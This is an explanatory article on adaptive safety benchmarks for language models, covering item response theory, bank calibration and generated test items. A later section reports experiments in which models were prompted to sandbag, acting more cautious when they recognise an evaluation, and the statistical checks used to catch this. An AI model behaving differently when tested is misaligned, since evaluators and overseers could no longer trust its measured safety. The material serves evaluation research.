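# Adaptive safety benchmarks and how to record them in a standard form

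## What makes a safety benchmark adaptive

A safety benchmark is a standard test of how an AI model behaves when something could go wrong. It might test whether the model refuses to help with a weapon, or whether it encourages a user's delusions. For most benchmarks, the developers write hundreds or thousands of prompts, every model answers the same ones, and the score is usually the share of answers that a grader counts as safe. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (Vidgen, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) describes a large example, with 43,090 prompts that an industry and academic consortium built from templates.

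In an adaptive benchmark, at least some of the content depends on the tested model's earlier answers, so two models can take the same benchmark and face mostly different questions. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) presents ATLAS, an adaptive system built on five existing question sets, including TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model's answers are factually sound. ATLAS gives each model only a few dozen questions, chosen to suit that model. Across the five sets, the tests that different models received overlapped by only 11 to 23 percent. On TruthfulQA, the strictest precision setting used 48 questions on average, so overlap at those rates would leave two models with about five to eleven questions in common. Both models are still scored on the same TruthfulQA scale. Most of these question sets measure general ability rather than safety, but the same method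 works for safety tests.

### Once round the loop

The target is the model or system under test. An item is a single prompt, question or scenario in the test. The judge is the person, program or other model that scores the target's response.

*Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva et al., 2026) applies the adaptive loop to six safety benchmarks, including HarmBench, a set of 400 harmful requests. The algorithm starts with a neutral estimate of how safe the target is. It then uses item response theory, the statistical method behind many computerised school and licensing exams, to pick the unused item whose answer should most reduce the uncertainty in that estimate. The target responds, the response counts as safe (1) or unsafe (0), and the algorithm updates its estimate and picks another item. The next item tends to be harder after a safe response and easier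 after an unsafe one.

An adaptive run needs a stopping rule, which is the condition that ends it. A budget limits the items, turns, attempts or computation that the evaluator will use on one target. Spagliardi and colleagues use the budget as the stopping rule, ending the loop after a preset number of items. ATLAS stops when the uncertainty about the target falls below a threshold, with a minimum of 30 items and a maximum of 500, so the length of the test also depends on the target.

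Neither loop generates new material. In other benchmarks, a language model called the evaluator writes items during the test or plays the user or the tools that the target interacts with. One model can serve as both evaluator and judge, but the roles are worth keeping apart because changing the evaluator alters what the target faces, while changing the judge alters how responses are scored and, if the scores help to choose the next item, what the target faces next.

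In symbols, let $x_t$ be the item at step $t$, $y_t$ the target's response and $s_t$ its score. The history after $t$ steps is

$$h_t = (x_1, y_1, s_1, \ldots, x_t, y_t, s_t),$$

and the next item is

$$x_{t+1} = \pi(h_t, c, u).$$

Here $\pi$ is the adaptation policy, the rule or model that turns the history into the next item. The configuration $c$ covers everything the evaluator sets in advance, such as the item bank, the instructions, the choice of evaluator model and the budget. Chance enters through $u$, which stands for all the random draws in the run, including the randomness in any text that an evaluator model writes. In a static benchmark the history drops out:

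$$x_{t+1} = \pi_{t+1}(c, u).$$

In a fixed benchmark, the target's answers don't affect which item appears in each position. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, as part of a much broader argument about AI among other adaptive actors. They write that a fixed test set "does not respond when the system improves".

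ATLAS illustrates every part of the formula. Every test on a given bank starts with the same item, the one whose difficulty is closest to the middle of the scale. From the second item on, the choice depends on the history, because the answers so far determine which items look informative. It also depends on chance, because ATLAS picks at random from the five most informative candidates. The same model tested twice could therefore get two different tests, even if it answered every shared item identically.

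So a benchmark can give different models different items without being adaptive. If it draws 100 prompts at random for each model, the differences come from $u$ and would exist even if the targets never answered. Bloom, a tool from the AI developer Anthropic that generates behavioural tests, is partly adaptive. It writes fresh scenarios on each run before the target has answered, and only the conversations that follow depend on the target.

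Some tests make only limited use of a model's earlier answers. For example, some methods give the model a short probe and use its answers to pick a subset of items for the rest of the test. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (Ling, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 119 papers on more efficient evaluation, classifies these methods as static compression because the subset stays fixed once the main evaluation starts. By the formula above, they are adaptive, with a single update. A test that runs through a fixed list but stops early once the result looks settled is adaptive only in its length.

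### Four designs that share the word "dynamic"

Much of the literature uses "dynamic" for at least four benchmark designs, without separating those that respond to the target from those that don't. *Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) defines a dynamic benchmark as a dataset plus a transformation that yields a new version at each point in time. This definition doesn't mention the target, and the survey groups LiveBench, which gains new questions every few months, with TreeEval, in which a model writes follow-up questions based on the target's response. *A Survey on Large Language Model Benchmarks* (Ni, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses the word for collections that only add tasks over time.

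Periodic regeneration is the one most easily mistaken for adaptation. QCRI, the Qatar Computing Research Institute, describes its SSPBench Safety as a dynamic benchmark. A pipeline expands seed topics into adversarial prompts, a judge model discards weak ones, and a panel of base models then answers the rest. Prompts that every panel model refuses, or that every panel model obeys, drop out. Later stages remove prompts too close to existing public benchmarks and favour those that separate models in the ranking. All of this responds to models, but to the panel's models, and it finishes before a new target arrives. Every model tested on a given version faces the same prompts. (A panel member that later took the test itself would be an awkward exception, since its own answers helped to select the items.)

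*LiveSecBench* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a continuously updated safety benchmark for Chinese-language applications that combines automated generation with human checking. *AILuminate* (2025) introduces version 1.0 of the MLCommons benchmark, which is renewed periodically and requires anyone publishing results to give the version number and declare results from retired versions obsolete. A version number is enough to identify the test when a benchmark is regenerated periodically, but not when it is adaptive, because two models tested on the same version may have seen different items.

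ATLAS selects items from a fixed bank, as do Spagliardi and colleagues. All the items exist before testing begins, and every target draws on the same bank, but each gets its own sequence of items.

A third design adds new items during the test. In *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026) start with a bank of items whose difficulties they calibrated on nine reference models. If a new target model is too strong or too weak for these items to measure it well, a search procedure creates new ones by combining a plain request with techniques that make it harder, such as a role-play frame. It tries them on the target and keeps those that the target passes about half the time. The search ends when the budget runs out or when a set number of rounds finds nothing new.

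The remaining design has a fixed scenario and an open conversation. *When No Benchmark Exists* (Gautam, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) presents SimpleAudit, a tool that uses a versioned pack of scenarios. The paper's validation used eight scenarios in Norwegian on safety and legal matters. An evaluator model opens each conversation, reads the target's reply and writes its next probe, up to a turn limit. A judge then grades the whole transcript for severity on a five-point scale. Anthropic's auditing tool Petri also runs multi-turn conversations from user-supplied scenarios. In the notation, such a benchmark is static at the level of scenarios and adaptive at the level of turns, where $x_{t+1}$ is the evaluator's next message. The scenario list alone does not show that the benchmark is adaptive.

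| Design | What two targets share | What depends on the target's answers | Adaptive? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Periodic regeneration | Every item in a given version | Nothing | No | SSPBench Safety (QCRI) |
| Choice from a fixed bank | The bank | Which items appear, and sometimes how many | Yes | ATLAS (Li and colleagues) |
| New items written for the target | The generating procedure and any starting bank | The content of the new items | Yes | Dynamic Boundary Evaluation (Wang and colleagues) |
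| Fixed scenario, responsive turns | The scenarios | Every message after the target's first reply | Yes | SimpleAudit (Gautam and colleagues) |

Real benchmarks mix these designs. *SecProbe* (2026) tests coding agents on security vulnerabilities. A group of construction models first answers tasks, and their results guide the writing of further tasks. Later agents get a selection from the finished collection, and their responses change neither the tasks nor their difficulty values. The construction models are therefore tested under the third design in the table, and the later agents under the second. It is probably better to ask whether a particular run was adaptive, and in what respect, than whether the benchmark as a whole is.

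### Why evaluators want adaptation

One reason to update a safety benchmark is that published items leak. Vidgen and colleagues point out that prompts on the open web can end up in training data, and that developers can also deliberately tune their models to a known test. Either way, the score rises without the model's weaknesses being fixed. According to *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026), a study of how safety benchmark developers view their own tests, the field has no established norms for when to revise or retire a benchmark, and people keep citing old ones long after conditions have changed.

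Adaptation only partly solves the problem of exposed test items. Selecting items adaptively from a public bank leaves the bank as exposed as before. Writing new items helps, but so does periodically regenerating the items, which keeps them identical for every model.

Scores also cluster near the maximum. Spagliardi and colleagues found that 67 of 77 models scored above 0.95 on the Anthropic Red Team benchmark, a set of 1,000 adversarial dialogues written by people. A score of 0.957 still means about 43 unsafe answers in 1,000, while 0.999 means one, but most of the items don't help tell such models apart. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites a study in which 29 of 60 well-known benchmarks were highly or very highly saturated, meaning that they could barely separate the top models.

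Saturation does not make a benchmark invalid, as *EvalSafetyGap* cautions. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) adds that models whose scores converge near the top of a well-made test may have mastered it, and for a safety test that is the hoped-for result. An evaluator who responds by looking for harder items starts measuring where the model begins to fail instead of how often it fails on the original requests. Both are reasonable things to measure.

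Reducing the number of responses needed is the best-quantified argument for adaptive benchmarks, but perhaps the weakest for adaptation itself. Spagliardi and colleagues estimate that the full set of modern safety benchmarks requires around 100,000 responses. In their study, adaptive selection closely reproduced the full benchmark's ranking of models (a rank correlation above 0.90) with at least 80 percent fewer responses, on every benchmark where that level of agreement was attainable. But fixed subsets, chosen once and given to every model, also reduced the number of responses by 80 to 99.8 percent. An evaluator who only wants to rank models with fewer responses can therefore often use a fixed subset. Ling and colleagues note that adaptive runs can also take longer, because each item has to wait for the previous answer, while a static list can be sent all at once.

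The remaining reason is that models fail in different areas, so a uniform test puts as much effort into areas where a model never fails as into those where it often does. Anthropic used Bloom to measure four behaviours in 16 models, most of which now have successors. It reported the elicitation rate, here the share of conversations in which the judge scored the behaviour 7 or higher out of 10. Kimi K2 Thinking had a rate of 0.02 for going along with a user's delusions, but between 0.42 and 0.74 for the other three behaviours. Claude Opus 4.5 had a rate of 0.00 for that behaviour and for sabotage under instruction, but 0.43 for favouring itself when asked to judge.

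A static test with four categories would have caught those contrasts too. The need for adaptation is clearer inside a conversation. If a target partly refuses or agrees only on a condition, a revealing next message would address that refusal or condition, and nobody can write that message in advance for every model.

### What a static test keeps

An advantage of a static test is that it gives every target the same prompts, whereas an adaptive benchmark deliberately varies them. If two models score differently on a static test, the difference may come from the models, from chance in their answers or from the judge, but not from one model getting easier questions. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) warns that even minor changes to a prompt may substantially affect safety judgments, and therefore recommends that developers lock and version prompts, judge models and scoring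 rules.

A static test is also easy to run again. Someone with the list, the settings and the judge can put the same questions to next year's model, or repeat last year's test to check a surprising result. The questions stay the same even though the target's answers may vary between runs. In an adaptive test, the questions depend on earlier answers, so a small early difference can send two runs down separate paths. Ling and colleagues say that separate paths complicate direct comparison and reproduction, and they ask for complete logs of the path each model took.

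Writers who compare static and dynamic benchmarks tend to recommend them for different purposes. *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of AI systems that fix bugs, recommends static benchmarks for rigorously comparing methods under a stable protocol, and dynamic ones for assessing the newest models, where contamination is the main worry. The survey uses "dynamic" loosely, but its distinction applies fairly well to adaptive benchmarks. The fixed subsets of Spagliardi and colleagues fall somewhere between the two. Every model gets the same short list of items, which keeps the conditions equal, but some of the items will probably reveal little about some models.

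## Choosing the next item from a fixed bank

The usual way to choose items from a fixed bank is computerised adaptive testing, which psychologists developed for human exams. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to language models, and Spagliardi and colleagues later extended it to safety tests. Ai2's *Fluid language model benchmarking*, a short account from the institute where most of Hofmann's team works, compares a static benchmark to giving primary school pupils and university students the same exam. A question that distinguishes between the pupils will probably reveal nothing about the students.

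The method assumes that the target's responses to all items in the bank depend on a single number, the target's ability. To choose items that estimate this number precisely, the evaluator needs to know how hard each item is and how well it separates models of different ability. Measuring these properties takes a lot of testing before the first target can be evaluated.

### Calibrating the bank

To calibrate a bank, the evaluator gives all of its items to a large group of models and notes which model passed which item. In a safety test, a pass usually means that the judge counted the response as safe. A statistical program then fits an item response model to the table of passes and failures. Both safety studies discussed below use the two-parameter model:

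$$P = \sigma(a(\theta - b)), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

The probability that a model passes an item is $P = \sigma(a(\theta - b))$, where the logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. The model's ability, $\theta$, is in a safety test its tendency to give responses that count as passes. The item's difficulty, $b$, is the ability at which a model has an even chance of passing. The item's discrimination, $a$, is a positive number that sets how steeply the chance of passing rises with ability around that point. A model whose ability is one unit above an item's difficulty passes with probability 0.73 if $a = 1$ and 0.88 if $a = 2$.

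The scale for $\theta$ has no natural zero. By convention, the models in the calibration group have an average ability of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so a target at $\theta = 1$ is roughly one standard deviation above the average model in that group.

The same two item parameters determine how much an answer would reveal. The usual measure is Fisher information:

$$I(\theta) = a^2 P(1 - P).$$

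The product $P(1 - P)$ is largest, at 0.25, when the target has an even chance of passing, and shrinks towards zero as the outcome becomes certain. Information also depends on the square of discrimination, so an item with twice the discrimination can give up to four times the information. An adaptive test therefore favours items that discriminate sharply and that the target passes about half the time.

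Other versions of the model have fewer or more parameters. ATLAS, the adaptive system from the previous section, adds a third parameter for the chance that a weak model passes an item anyway, for example by guessing on a multiple-choice question. *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (Balkır, Pernthaller and colleagues, 2026) uses one discrimination value for the whole bank but allows scores anywhere between 0 and 1. Such scores would suit safety judges who grade severity. Spagliardi and colleagues convert severity grades to safe or unsafe, and acknowledge that this loses information.

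### An example with three items

Suppose a bank holds three items and the evaluator knows nothing yet about the target. The starting assumption (the prior) is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so the first estimate is $\theta = 0$.

| Item | $a$ | $b$ | Information at $\theta = 0$ | Information after a pass on item 1 ($\theta \approx 0.49$) | Information after a failure on item 1 ($\theta \approx -0.49$) |
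|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.563 | already used | already used |
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.197 | 0.234 | 0.150 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.305 | 0.625 | 0.128 |

At $\theta = 0$ the target has an even chance on item 1, which gives $1.5^2 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.563$. That is the highest value in the column, so item 1 comes first.

The evaluator scores the response and updates the estimate. Spagliardi and colleagues use the value of $\theta$ that is most probable given both the prior and the answers so far. With this prior, it is the solution of

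$$\theta = \sum_j a_j (s_j - P_j(\theta)),$$

where the sum runs over the items used so far, and $s_j$ is 1 for a pass on item $j$ and 0 for a failure. An unexpected pass raises the estimate by more than an expected one, and the prior holds it back towards zero.

After a pass on item 1, the equation becomes $\theta = 1.5(1 - \sigma(1.5\theta))$. It has no simple closed-form solution, but Newton's method, which improves a guess by repeated small corrections, solves it quickly. At $\theta = 0$, the right side exceeds the left by 0.75. Dividing that gap by 1 plus the information from item 1 gives a first estimate of $0.75 / 1.5625 = 0.48$. A second correction raises it to 0.487, and further ones barely change it. A failure gives the same value with the opposite sign, $-0.487$, because item 1's difficulty equals the starting estimate.

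The two outcomes lead to different second items. At $\theta \approx 0.49$, the target has a 19 percent chance of passing item 3, so that item's information is $2^2 \times 0.19 \times 0.81$, or about 0.625 using the unrounded probability. Item 2 has only 0.234, so item 3 comes next. At $\theta \approx -0.49$, the chance of passing item 3 drops to about 3 percent. Failure is so likely that even a sharply discriminating item provides little information. Item 2 comes next because its information is slightly higher, at 0.150 compared with 0.128 for item 3.

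With a second answer, there are four possible results:

| Item 1 | Second item | Estimated ability | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | Item 3, pass | 1.21 | 0.66 |
| Pass | Item 3, fail | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Fail | Item 2, pass | −0.01 | 0.75 |
| Fail | Item 2, fail | −0.60 | 0.79 |

Two of the four targets each passed one of two items, but their ability estimates are 0.30 and −0.01. The share of passes is a poor score for an adaptive test because the procedure selects items that each target is expected to pass about half the time. The evaluator therefore has to report results on the ability scale or convert them into an expected score on the full bank.

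The standard error in the last column is $1/\sqrt{1 + \sum_j I_j}$, where the 1 comes from the prior. Even item 3 can supply at most $2^2 \times 0.25 = 1$ unit of information, so reaching a standard error of 0.3 would take at least eleven such items, all closely matched to the target, and reaching 0.1 would take about a hundred. The standard error falls roughly as one over the square root of the number of items. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) reports the same pattern.

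Balkır and colleagues stop testing when the ranking is settled, rather than after a fixed number of items or at a set precision. They test several models together, and after each answer they compute the probability that each model is better than the one ranked just below it. Models whose ranks are clear stop receiving items, while closely matched models continue until the evaluator can order them confidently or the budget runs out. Compared with adaptive tests of fixed length, this stopping rule saved another 32 percent of items. The length of a target's test therefore depends on which other models take part.

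### How much the choice of items saves

Hofmann and colleagues calibrated six ability benchmarks on 102 models and then tested six other models at many points during their training. On MMLU, a broad set of knowledge questions, they got steadier and more valid results than random selection with a fiftieth of the items. They also measured the effects of the method's two parts separately. Scoring on the ability scale, which doesn't require an adaptive test, made results better at predicting performance on related benchmarks. Adaptive selection mainly reduced the jumps between successive training checkpoints.

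*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of safety benchmarks. The team collected responses from up to 192 models on eight benchmarks with 5,255 items in total. The benchmarks cover harmful requests, harmless requests that models wrongly refuse, health-related harms and truthfulness. To test adaptive selection, the team repeatedly calibrated the items on three quarters of the models, then tried to predict the remaining models' full benchmark scores from a few items.

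About ten adaptively chosen items were enough for a useful estimate on three of the benchmarks: HarmBench, the similar SORRY-Bench, and OR-Bench-Hard, which contains harmless requests that look harmful. That is 97 to 99 percent fewer items than in the full benchmarks. The rank correlation with the full results was between 0.92 and 0.94, where 1 would mean an identical order.

A random set of ten items requires just as little testing, though, so the benefit of adaptive selection is its gain in accuracy over random selection. With ten items, adaptive selection reduced the error in the predicted score by 18 to 34 percent compared with random selection. With 25 items, the reduction was 4 to 21 percent. With 50 items, random subsets matched or beat adaptive selection on five of the eight benchmarks.

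Adaptive selection kept its advantage longer when the aim was a combined score over all eight benchmarks. Random selection needed about 55 items to match the accuracy of 25 adaptively chosen ones, and beyond 100 items the two methods were almost equally accurate.

Spagliardi and colleagues found similarly uneven results across their six benchmarks. Each trial held out ten models for testing and calibrated on the rest. The table shows the rank correlation with the full benchmark at the test length where adaptive selection first reached 0.90. Adaptive selection never reached 0.90 on SafetyBench, a large multiple-choice set, so that row shows the longest test the team tried.

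| Benchmark | Items in the bank | Items used | Adaptive | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 5,694 | 6 | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 1,000 | 51 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| HarmBench | 400 | 17 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| SafetyBench | 11,435 | over 3,000 | 0.82 | 0.97 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100 | 20 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| WMDP (biology) | 1,273 | 78 | 0.90 | 0.86 |

On AIR-Bench the advantage is large but disappears at about 50 items. Spagliardi and colleagues explain that only a few of its items discriminate sharply. The adaptive procedure uses those first, and then only ordinary ones remain, while a growing random sample picks up some of the sharp items by chance. They suggest checking how much discrimination varies within a bank before deciding whether adaptation is worthwhile. This is only a rough guide, because SimpleSafetyTests has the least variation of the six and still benefits clearly.

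On HarmBench, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found a benefit at ten items, while Spagliardi and colleagues found none. These results may not conflict, because the two teams used different models and versions of the item set. Fonseca Rivera's team also measured error in the predicted score, while Spagliardi's measured ranking, and a procedure can improve a score estimate without changing the order of the models.

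SafetyBench is the more worrying case. When Spagliardi and colleagues chose items at random but still estimated ability with the item response model, the correlation was also 0.97. So the ability estimate worked, and the loss in correlation came from how the procedure chose items. Using a fixed subset that had to cover all levels of difficulty recovered part of that loss, raising the correlation to 0.91.

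Adaptive selection from a bank is most useful when each response is expensive and the budget allows only a few dozen items. If the budget allows several hundred, a random sample is simpler and often as good.

### One scale for several abilities

A single ability scale makes sense only if the items measure one thing. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested this by estimating each model's ability separately on each of the eight benchmarks and checking which abilities were correlated across models. One underlying factor explained 47 percent of the variation between models, two explained 69 percent and three 77 percent. The team calls the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. Its statistical tests gave conflicting results on whether the third factor was needed, so the firmer conclusion is that there are at least two.

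Refusal strictness shows the problem most clearly. Models that did well on HarmBench also did well on SORRY-Bench (a correlation of 0.89) but tended to do badly on OR-Bench-Hard (correlations between −0.67 and −0.77 with the other two). A model that refuses nearly everything passes the harmful requests and fails the harmless ones. A single scale fitted to all the items mostly measured how readily a model refuses, so a high score could mean either good judgment about harmful requests or just a tendency to refuse any request.

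Better item selection can't fix an average whose benchmarks cancel each other out. Scores from 25 random items had a rank correlation of 0.65 with the plain average of all eight benchmarks. Reversing the direction of OR-Bench-Hard, so that it no longer cancelled out the other refusal tests, raised the correlation to 0.82, a bigger improvement than any selection method the team tried. The reversed average is easier to estimate, but it rewards refusing harmless requests, so an evaluator who wants to penalise overcautious models should report the abilities separately.

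Hofmann and colleagues found that a separate scale for each benchmark worked better than either a single scale across all their benchmarks or statistical models that estimate several abilities. Separate scales are the safer choice for now, but a single benchmark can still mix abilities. As Spagliardi and colleagues point out, a model may resist direct harmful requests and still be vulnerable to instructions hidden in a document.

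Short adaptive tests can miss such weaknesses. AIR-Bench sorts its prompts into 314 risk categories, and six items can cover only a few of them. Six items may rank the models well, because models that are safer in one category are usually safer in others, but they would almost certainly miss a model that is dangerous in only one category. Li and colleagues, who developed ATLAS, recommend content balancing, which requires the test to cover each area. This seems essential for a safety test, even though each requirement makes the procedure skip some of the most informative items.

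### Calibration with too few models, or the wrong ones

Exams for people usually have thousands of test-takers for calibration, while language model studies have far fewer and often many more items. For SafetyBench, Spagliardi and colleagues had 29 models and set ten aside, so they estimated two parameters for each of 11,435 items from the answers of 19 models. Having so few models could explain the poor result on SafetyBench, although adaptive selection still helped a little on the biology questions in WMDP, which had equally few.

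With so few models, some items look better than they are. If all the stronger models happen to pass an item and all the weaker ones fail it, the estimate of its discrimination grows without limit. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues measured this effect by splitting their models into two halves and calibrating on each. The 25 items with the highest discrimination in one half kept only 28 percent of that discrimination in the other half on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, and 38 percent on HarmBench. When they added priors that pull extreme estimates towards ordinary values, the figures rose to 68 and 76 percent.

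Adaptive selection makes this kind of error worse because it favors items with the highest estimated discrimination. In the three-item example, suppose that the true discrimination of item 3 is 1.5 instead of 2.0. This is a drop of a quarter, about what the HarmBench items lost even with the priors. After a failure on item 1, item 3 would carry 0.154 units of information against 0.150 for item 2, so the procedure should have chosen item 3 instead of item 2. Item 3's maximum information would also fall from 1 to 0.56. The reported standard error would be too small, and a test that stops at a set precision would stop too soon.

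A possible remedy is to get more information from each calibration model. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* replaces passes and failures with each model's probability of passing. Starting from 100 models with pass or fail results, adding 50 models with probabilities improved the item estimates slightly more than adding another 100 with pass or fail results. However, this result assumes that the probabilities contain little noise, and the companies behind closed models often don't disclose them. An evaluator could estimate them by sending each prompt many times, but at a much higher cost.

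Calibration also uses up part of the savings. The study by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues needed up to about a million responses (192 models times 5,255 items). In the setting that Balkır and colleagues studied, it took about 70 model evaluations for the savings to equal the work spent on calibration. A group that plans to test five models once should probably run the whole benchmark.

Item parameters describe how a particular group of models responded, and Spagliardi and colleagues warn against treating them as fixed properties of the items. Translation can also change the parameters. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compares versions of two ability benchmarks in several languages. The items' order of difficulty partly carried over, with average correlations of about 0.5 between languages, but discrimination was much less stable. An evaluator who translates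 a safety bank should therefore recalibrate it.

New models pose the same problem. Using a set of science questions, Li and colleagues calibrated ATLAS on models released before May 2024 and then tested it on 322 later ones. The average error in the ability estimate rose from 0.084 to 0.126 at the strictest precision setting. When they held out a whole family of models with an unusual architecture, it rose only to 0.091. These losses are fairly mild, but science questions may be a favourable case. If developers tune a new model to a well-known safety benchmark, some hard items could become easy while others stay the same. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues say their results don't show that the same items will remain informative for future models.

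New models may also be too safe for the bank's items to measure precisely. For a target at $\theta = 4$, the best of the three items in the example gives only 0.045 units of information, about a twelfth of what item 1 gave at the start. On the Anthropic Red Team benchmark, the models that clustered near the maximum score had estimated abilities from 1.19 to 6.06. These estimates rank the safest models more finely, as Spagliardi and colleagues say, but the highest ones depend on very few unsafe answers, and a repeat of the test might reorder the models. Recalibrating on newer models would update the item parameters, if the evaluator also links the new scale to the old one, but it wouldn't make the items harder.

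### Models that recognise the test

All of this assumes that the target behaves during the test as it does in use, but a model that recognises an evaluation might not. Researchers call this sandbagging, though the term usually means deliberately doing badly on a test of dangerous abilities. In a safety test, the concern is instead that the model acts more cautiously than usual and so looks safer than it is.

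Item response theory offers a check that psychologists use to detect cheating and careless answers. A person-fit statistic measures how plausible a test-taker's pattern of answers is, given the estimated ability. A model that passes hard items and fails easy ones has an odd pattern, even if its total score looks normal. The most common version, $l_z$, starts from the log-likelihood of the answers:

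$$\ell = \sum_j \left[ s_j \ln P_j + (1 - s_j) \ln(1 - P_j) \right], \qquad l_z = \frac{\ell - E(\ell)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(\ell)}}.$$

Here $P_j$ is the probability of passing item $j$ at the estimated ability, and $E(\ell)$ and $\mathrm{Var}(\ell)$ are the mean and variance that $\ell$ would have if the model fitted. A strongly negative $l_z$ means the pattern is improbable.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested the check on 196 HarmBench items. They told models in a system prompt that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. In some runs the instruction applied to every item (uniform sandbagging). In others it applied only to the harm category where the model was weakest, or only when a trigger phrase appeared (selective sandbagging). They set the threshold so that the check would wrongly flag 10 percent of ordinary models.

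The check flagged 28 of the 31 runs that targeted one category and 29 of the 30 that used a trigger phrase. It flagged only 11 of the 31 runs with uniform sandbagging, and most of those came from a single wording of the prompt. With the other two wordings it flagged 4 of 21, not much above its false-alarm rate. A model that is more cautious on every item has the same pattern of answers as a safer model, so the pattern doesn't reveal the sandbagging.

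To catch uniform sandbagging, the team compared the model's ability on a 40-item test with an earlier estimate for the same model. Uniform caution raised the median estimate by 1.69, and the comparison flagged 84 percent of the uniform runs. Together, the two checks caught 94 to 97 percent of runs of every type. But a newly released model has no earlier estimate, and an earlier estimate is useful only if the model wasn't already sandbagging when it was made. Running both checks also gives an honest model two chances to be wrongly flagged.

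The team also compared stored responses item by item to check whether a provider had changed the model behind an unchanged name. One hosted model's answers differed from those it gave two months earlier on 33.6 percent of the TruthfulQA items, while ordinary variation would have explained about 2 percent. An earlier ability estimate for that model might no longer describe it, even if nobody had tried to deceive the evaluator.

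These experiments used models that followed an instruction to be cautious. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues acknowledge that a model trained to sandbag or one that varied its answers strategically might be harder to detect.

The statistic $l_z$ is also harder to use with adaptive tests. The 196 items were a fixed set with many easy and hard ones, whereas an adaptive test is designed to give each target items it has an even chance of passing. When $P_j$ is exactly 0.5 for every item, a pass and a failure add the same amount to $\ell$, so no pattern of answers can look unusual. Real items are never matched perfectly, but the better the adaptive test works, the less power $l_z$ has to detect odd patterns. *On the Performance of the lZ Person-Fit Statistic* reports that this power depends largely on the difficulty of the test.

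The usual thresholds are also unreliable. *Simplicity Above Elegance* (2026) cites an earlier proof that $l_z$ doesn't follow a standard normal distribution when ability is estimated. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues avoided this problem by taking their threshold, −0.87, from the results of 171 real models. The standard normal threshold, −1.28, would have missed some of the sandbagging. But a threshold from a fixed test doesn't carry over to an adaptive one, because the known distributions of such statistics don't apply to adaptive tests (Meijer and van Krimpen-Stoop, 2006, *Exploring new methods to detect person misfit in CAT*).

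Psychologists have developed alternatives for adaptive tests. Van Krimpen-Stoop (2001), in *CUSUM-based person-fit statistics for adaptive testing*, studied methods that keep a running total of the differences between actual and expected scores, so that a long run of surprising answers stands out. These methods detected odd patterns better than other statistics did, but they were designed for human test-takers, and none of the language model studies above used them.

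A simpler option, which none of these studies proposes, would be to give every target a fixed set of items alongside the adaptive ones and apply the person-fit check only to the fixed set. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues cut their test to 100 items, the check still flagged all 11 runs in which a plain prompt targeted one category. But 100 extra items is ten times the length of their shortest adaptive tests, so adding them would undo much of the reduction in test length.

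## Writing new items in response to the model

When a target is safer than every model that calibrated a fixed bank, the bank has few useful items left to select. The evaluator can instead have a language model write new items during the test. This removes the bank's limit on difficulty, but unlike the items in a good bank, the new ones haven't been checked for fairness or answered by enough models for the evaluator to know how hard they are. The available methods differ mainly in how they make up for this and in how much of the target's behaviour the writing model sees.

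### Asking for an item of a given difficulty

In *Raising the Bar*, Jiang, Yi and colleagues (2024) kept the adaptive test described above but replaced the item bank with a generator. Their method, GETA (Generative Evolving Testing of Values), starts from 15,000 existing questions on social bias, ethics and toxicity, and eight models' answers to them. They used this data to train three components together. The first uses a model's answers to estimate its ability, meaning how far the answers conform to human values. The second estimates an item's difficulty and discrimination from which models pass it. The third is the generator, a small language model (Llama 3 8B) that writes items to match a given difficulty and discrimination.

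GETA requests items whose difficulty matches the target model's current ability estimate, because these are the most informative. In each of ten rounds, the generator writes 100 items for each target, and all eight models answer them. GETA then estimates each item's difficulty and compares it with the requested difficulty. The ten items closest to the requested difficulty count towards the target's ability estimate. Items that miss by more than 0.5 are paired with their estimated difficulty and used to train the generator, so it learns to write items harder than any of the original questions. The run produces an ability estimate for each target and an updated generator.

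The generator never receives the text of the target's answers, so it can match a difficulty but can't follow up a particular weakness. All the targets share one generator, and item difficulties come from the whole group's answers, so each target's test depends on which other models take part.

GETA scores each target on only about 150 items, but generating them requires many more responses than scoring does. Ten rounds of 100 items for each of eight targets make 8,000 items, and if all eight models answer each item four times, the run needs about 256,000 responses.

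To validate GETA, Jiang and colleagues correlated its scores for the eight models with three outside measures: public safety leaderboards, unseen questions similar to the training data, and unseen questions of a different kind. They rescaled the correlations to run from 0 to 1, so 0.5 presumably means no relationship. They also removed parts of GETA to see what each contributed.

| Version | Leaderboards | Similar questions | Different questions | Average |
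|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full GETA | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Generator not updated during the test | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.87 |
| Fixed bank in place of the generator | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Generator, but conventional estimation of ability and difficulty | 0.43 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Fixed bank and conventional estimation | 0.64 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.76 |

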